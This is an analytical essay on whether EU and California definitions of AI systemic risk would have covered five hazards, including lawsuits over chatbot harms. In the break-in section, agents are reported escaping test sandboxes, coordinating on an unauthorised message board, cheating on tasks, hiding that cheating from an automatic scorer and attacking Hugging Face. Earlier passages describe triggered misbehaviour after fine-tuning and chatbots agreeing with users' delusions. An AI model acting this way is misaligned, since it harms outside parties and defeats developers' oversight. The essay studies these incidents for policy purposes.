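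Lead time is poor under all three definitions. A customer may do the fine-tuning months after release, so the developer would have to fine-tune copies of its own model first and ask them enough questions to detect the problem. If 6% of answers are bad, ten questions have a 54% chance of producing no bad answer, while 50 questions have only a 5% chance. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved about half the time when the prompt contained a trigger, and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A tester who didn't know the trigger could ask 1,000 questions and still have at least a 37% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

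### Chatbots said to encourage delusions and suicide

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The complaint cites the death of a 16-year-old who took his own life after long conversations with ChatGPT. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states had suits against the company by November. The states say that its chatbot encourages paranoia, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

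These are allegations, and to prove them a state has to separate the chatbot's contribution to a death from everything else in the person's life, which is difficult even with a full transcript.

It is much easier to show that the harm was foreseeable. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. That August, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a journal editorial whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. In October 2024, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that by September 2025 California's attorney general was discussing such harms with OpenAI's chief executive. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), from a private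 suit in December 2025, alleges that one user's delusions were a "foreseeable consequence" of OpenAI's decision to cut safety testing short.

If anything here was a surprise, it was how soon so many people were affected, so this is a surprise of timing.

Still, the hazard fits none of the three definitions well. SB 53 leaves it out because the harms are separate incidents. The Code's entry on harmful manipulation seems to require a manipulator, and there is none when a chatbot agrees with a user's delusion.

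That leaves the open search. Harm to users' mental health is clearly a risk to public health, and possibly a large one. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 people a week. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, but if ChatGPT worsened the symptoms of one in a hundred, 5,600 people would be affected.

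The definition is hard to apply here because it requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Belgian man's chatbot ran on a model descended from GPT-J, a free model with only 6 billion parameters. If such a weak model can cause this harm, a developer can say that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. An official could answer that a stronger model, with a better memory and a more convincing manner, is more dangerous to the same user. Both arguments are reasonable, so it is uncertain whether the risk meets the definition.

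This hazard is missing from the lists because California's legislators chose to write about catastrophes, not because they lacked imagination. They did not intend to cover harms that affect people one at a time, so after the deaths, states had to use consumer law instead.

### Hacking ability that came seven months early

Claude Mythos Preview is the simplest of the five cases. In its June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model brought a practical gain in finding them.

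Little about Mythos was surprising except its timing, because there had been plenty of warnings. In July 2025, the Code named the automatic discovery of vulnerabilities. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. In February 2026, two months before the Mythos announcement, OpenAI gave one of its own models a "high" rating for cybersecurity.

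Mythos falls under cyber offence, one of the four named risks. A developer's lawyer and an official would have agreed on that in January 2026, though they might have disagreed about how many weeks of testing it required. The open search would probably have identified the same risk, but more slowly. SB 53 covers only part of the hazard, since its list probably excludes cases where a hacker directs the model.

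However, a good definition doesn't make a forecast accurate. If a developer had expected models to reach this level in November 2026, with a range of dates starting in August, safeguards ready by August would still have been four months late. Only a wider range or more frequent testing during training might have prevented that delay, which better wording could not have done.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

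In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking and ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to have no route to the open internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a contractor from Redwood Research, describes how the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of its three authors, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

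The agents' goal was fairly trivial. Some had concluded that they couldn't solve their test tasks honestly, and within hours they had found a general way to cheat. They then worried that the automatic scorer would mark them down for it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so for several reasons, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They often tried to hide the cheating from the scorer, but Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

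Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI learned only later that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI had some reason to expect this. In September 2024, its report on the o1 model described a hacking exercise in which part of the test was broken, and the model got the answer anyway by going through a badly configured part of the test system. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in April 2026 an early version of Mythos broke out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, and then went further than the researcher had asked. OpenAI's first security hire, Ariel Herbert-Voss, told KQED that the company had worked on what happens when models become good enough to "reward-hack their way through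 the infrastructure", meaning that they attack the systems around a task to get a good score. An earlier METR report had also documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The agents' earlier behavior was also a warning. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, at least five weeks before the period METR examined. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes a similar point in its headline.

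On the other hand, few people expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves, recruit each other and attack an outside company over the scoring of a test. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the behaviour matched old predictions in general, but admitted to having predicted none of the details accurately. The comment comes close to the definition of a surprise of route.

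The Code covers the break-in well under two of its named risks, cyber offence and loss of control. The difficulty is when the duties apply. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a duty to finish an assessment before the model goes on the market would never have applied to it. Whether the lighter duties during development applied depends on how the Act's research exemption is read, a question the Commission has not yet settled.

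SB 53 has the opposite problem. It requires a large developer's framework to address the risks of internal use, so the general duty existed in July. But the break-in killed nobody and didn't cause a billion dollars of damage, and KQED concludes that OpenAI had no duty to report it. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

That second point is open to argument. The Act's critical safety incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Act makes an exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so a state lawyer could argue that the exception doesn't apply. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and hardly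 ever a person. The argument would be close, and nobody could have known the answer in June.

### What California has to prove

The California Attorney General's Office sued over the break-in on 16 November 2026, relying on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the state's power to act against a public nuisance, which is roughly a condition that harms or endangers a whole community or a large number of people. The lawsuit doesn't depend on SB 53's definition.

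The state says that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed their safeguards for testing, and used a test environment with exploitable flaws and too little oversight. It alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already got out. Meanwhile, OpenAI was telling the public that it tested its models under strict control, which the state calls misleading. The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of withholding details.

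California wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone. It is also asking for civil penalties.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the press that the suit singles the company out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a blog post that relays reports from the Guardian and the BBC, the company also said that most of the cases it has found were of low severity, with little or no impact. As of 17 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no reply in court.

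The argument about every major lab could hurt OpenAI as much as it helps. If all the leading developers had seen their models misbehave in this way, a prudent developer would have expected it. But if none of them could prevent it, OpenAI can say it was no more careless than the rest. Four advocacy groups have tried to block that defense. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which they filed four days before the state's suit, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together.

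If the case reaches a judgment, the court will have to choose how specifically to describe what happened, as the judges did in the cases about burning oil and the exploding lamp. By July 2026 it was foreseeable, on almost any view, that a model under test would attack somebody else's computers, but probably not that hundreds of agents would set up a secret message board and attack a company to find out how a test is scored. The complaint uses something close to the broader description when it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable in light of" the decision to run dangerous models in a flawed environment. That seems fairer, because OpenAI could know that the sandbox had to contain the models without predicting the message board.

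The court would also need to know what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. METR's investigation can't show this, because OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in relation to the attack, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigation also didn't cover how effective the safeguards were, and the investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. If staff saw the signs and ignored them, the state can rely on what the company actually knew, but if they missed them, it has to show that proper monitoring would have detected them.

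Nuisance may be the harder claim. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes although they knew it was dangerous. The companies had sold the paint to the public, and it was in thousands of houses. OpenAI, by contrast, was testing a prototype on its own computers and never meant to release it. The state argues that the next escape puts anyone connected to the internet at risk, and the court will have to decide whether that danger is enough to count as a nuisance.

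California could win on the claim about misleading statements without any ruling on what was foreseeable. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, the promise would have been misleading even if the agents had stayed in their sandboxes.

The state's complaint says that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and treats this as proof that the company knew the danger. This is awkward because a competitor that had never published anything about the risk would be harder to sue.

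### Weaknesses in cryptography

Banks, browsers and governments rely on cryptography to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reports that Mythos, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had been reviewing the design for two years when Mythos found the attack in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

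No product was using HAWK, so the discovery put nobody in danger. It did some good, because cryptographers want weak designs to fail before anyone relies on them.

The announcement of 5 December is more serious. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies say that while testing unreleased models, each separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid.

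Cryptographers had expected quantum computers to break some of today's methods. They have known since 1994 that a large enough one could break several of the most widely used, and in 2025 Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to finish replacing them by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Researchers had also broken new designs with ordinary mathematics. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, another candidate for a quantum-resistant standard, in about an hour on a single processor core. And in 2019, Aron Gohr used a neural network to improve an attack on a weakened version of a cipher. So the hazard was known, and there were early signs that AI could contribute to it. The surprise seems to have been how the hazard arose, since most planning assumed that the danger would come from quantum computers.

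Cyber offence probably covers finding these weaknesses, since the Code gives the automatic discovery of vulnerabilities as an example. An attacker could use a flaw in a theorem's assumptions to read other people's messages, just as they could use a bug in a program, though a developer might object that the two are different. The open search would cover it too. Hazards often fail its condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, but this one meets it easily because weaker models hadn't found these weaknesses.

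SB 53 probably doesn't cover this hazard, which is neither an unsupervised attack by the model nor a single incident. The model works out the mathematics, and humans would then use the result to break in, perhaps in thousands of separate thefts over several years.

Cryptography also reveals a weakness in all three definitions that the other cases don't show. The definitions cover the risks of a model, on the assumption that the developer can reduce those risks by restricting the model, training it to refuse or withdrawing it. In cryptography, the danger may lie in the method the model produces. Once someone has written the method down, another person can use it without the model, and withdrawing the model wouldn't prevent that. The developer has to protect the method as carefully as the weights (the trained network's numbers). The companies did withhold their methods, but neither SB 53's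 list nor the Code's includes this as a separate duty.

### The results side by side

The first table gives the closest earlier publications and the type of surprise.

| Hazard | When it became public | What people had published before | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning | February 2025 | Fine-tuning weakens safeguards (October 2023) | Nearest to kind |
| Chatbots and delusions or suicide | State suits from June 2026 | A reported death and a psychiatrist's warning (2023) | Timing |
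| Hacking ability of Mythos | April 2026 | The Code's list (July 2025), OpenAI's "high" rating (February 2026) | Timing |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 2026 | A model working around a broken test (September 2024), the Mythos escape (April 2026) | Route |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | July and December 2026 | A neural network's attack on a weakened cipher (2019), a human break of SIKE (2022) | Route |

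In the second table, "certainty" means how likely a developer and an official would have been to agree beforehand on whether the definition covered the hazard.

| Hazard | Definition | Coverage | Lead time | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Open search | Possible | Only if the developer tests fine-tuned copies | Low |
| | Four named risks | Partial, as loss of control | The same | Low |
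| | SB 53 | No | None | High |
| Chatbots | Open search | Arguable | Before release, if the developer accepts the risk | Low |
| | Four named risks | Probably not | None | Medium |
| | SB 53 | No | None | High |
| Mythos | Open search | Yes | Before release | Medium |
| | Four named risks | Yes | Before release, unclear for internal use | High |
| | SB 53 | Partial | Includes internal use | Low for attacks that a human directs |
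| Break-in | Open search | Yes | Doubtful, because of the research exemption | Medium |
| | Four named risks | Yes | Doubtful, for the same reason | Medium |
| | SB 53 | As a risk, yes; as an incident, probably not | Includes internal use | Low |
| Cryptography | Open search | Yes | Before release | Medium |
| | Four named risks | Probably | Before release | Medium |
| | SB 53 | Probably not | None | Medium |

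The four named risks cover more than one might expect from a list. Their entries are short and describe a type of harm without requiring a death toll or a particular degree of human supervision, so they cover the break-in and probably the cryptography. SB 53 names similar dangers but includes them only when they arise in much narrower ways, and it fully covers none of the five hazards. How broadly a drafter describes each entry seems to matter more here than whether the text is labeled a list or a principle.

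The open search matters most in the chatbot case, where the named risks probably give no protection. A developer would also have the best excuse for ending the search early in that case.

The definitions mostly covered hacking, and it was widely known that models might become good at it. The main problems in the two hacking cases were that the Mythos jump came earlier than forecast and that the break-in happened during a test, when the EU duties are least clear.

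### How far to trust five cases

The four named risks clearly or probably cover three of the five hazards, or 60%. With so few hazards, the true rate for all new AI hazards could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%, even if the sample were random. It isn't random, because all five hazards became famous and all involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which publish more about their failures than many of their competitors. A hazard that a developer found early and fixed quietly would count in favour of a definition, but it wouldn't make the news.

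The classification also benefits from hindsight. The 2024 report on o1 is easy to find once the break-in has shown what to look for. In June 2026, it was one of many hundreds of documents about odd behaviour in AI models, and most of the others haven't led to anything. Describing the five hazards more narrowly would turn up fewer earlier warnings and more surprises of kind. A fairer test would give people who don't know what happened only the documents that existed a month before each event, mixed with warnings that came to nothing, and ask which harms they expected.

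Some of the laws weren't in force when these hazards appeared. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, six months after Betley's paper, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The AI Office got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. For the earlier events, the table shows what a definition would have covered, but not whether anyone would have complied with the law.

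The experts who drafted the Code finished it in July 2025, and California's legislature passed SB 53 that September, so both groups could already have read about emergent misalignment and the first chatbot deaths. If the Code mentions misalignment, that proves little about whether it can cope with something nobody expected. Only the jump in hacking, the break-in and the cryptography came after the drafters had finished, and these are surprises of timing and route. The one hazard that comes close to a surprise of kind appeared before either text existed, so none of the three definitions has yet faced such a surprise in public.

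One may already have happened, since OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and the public doesn't know what most of those incidents were.
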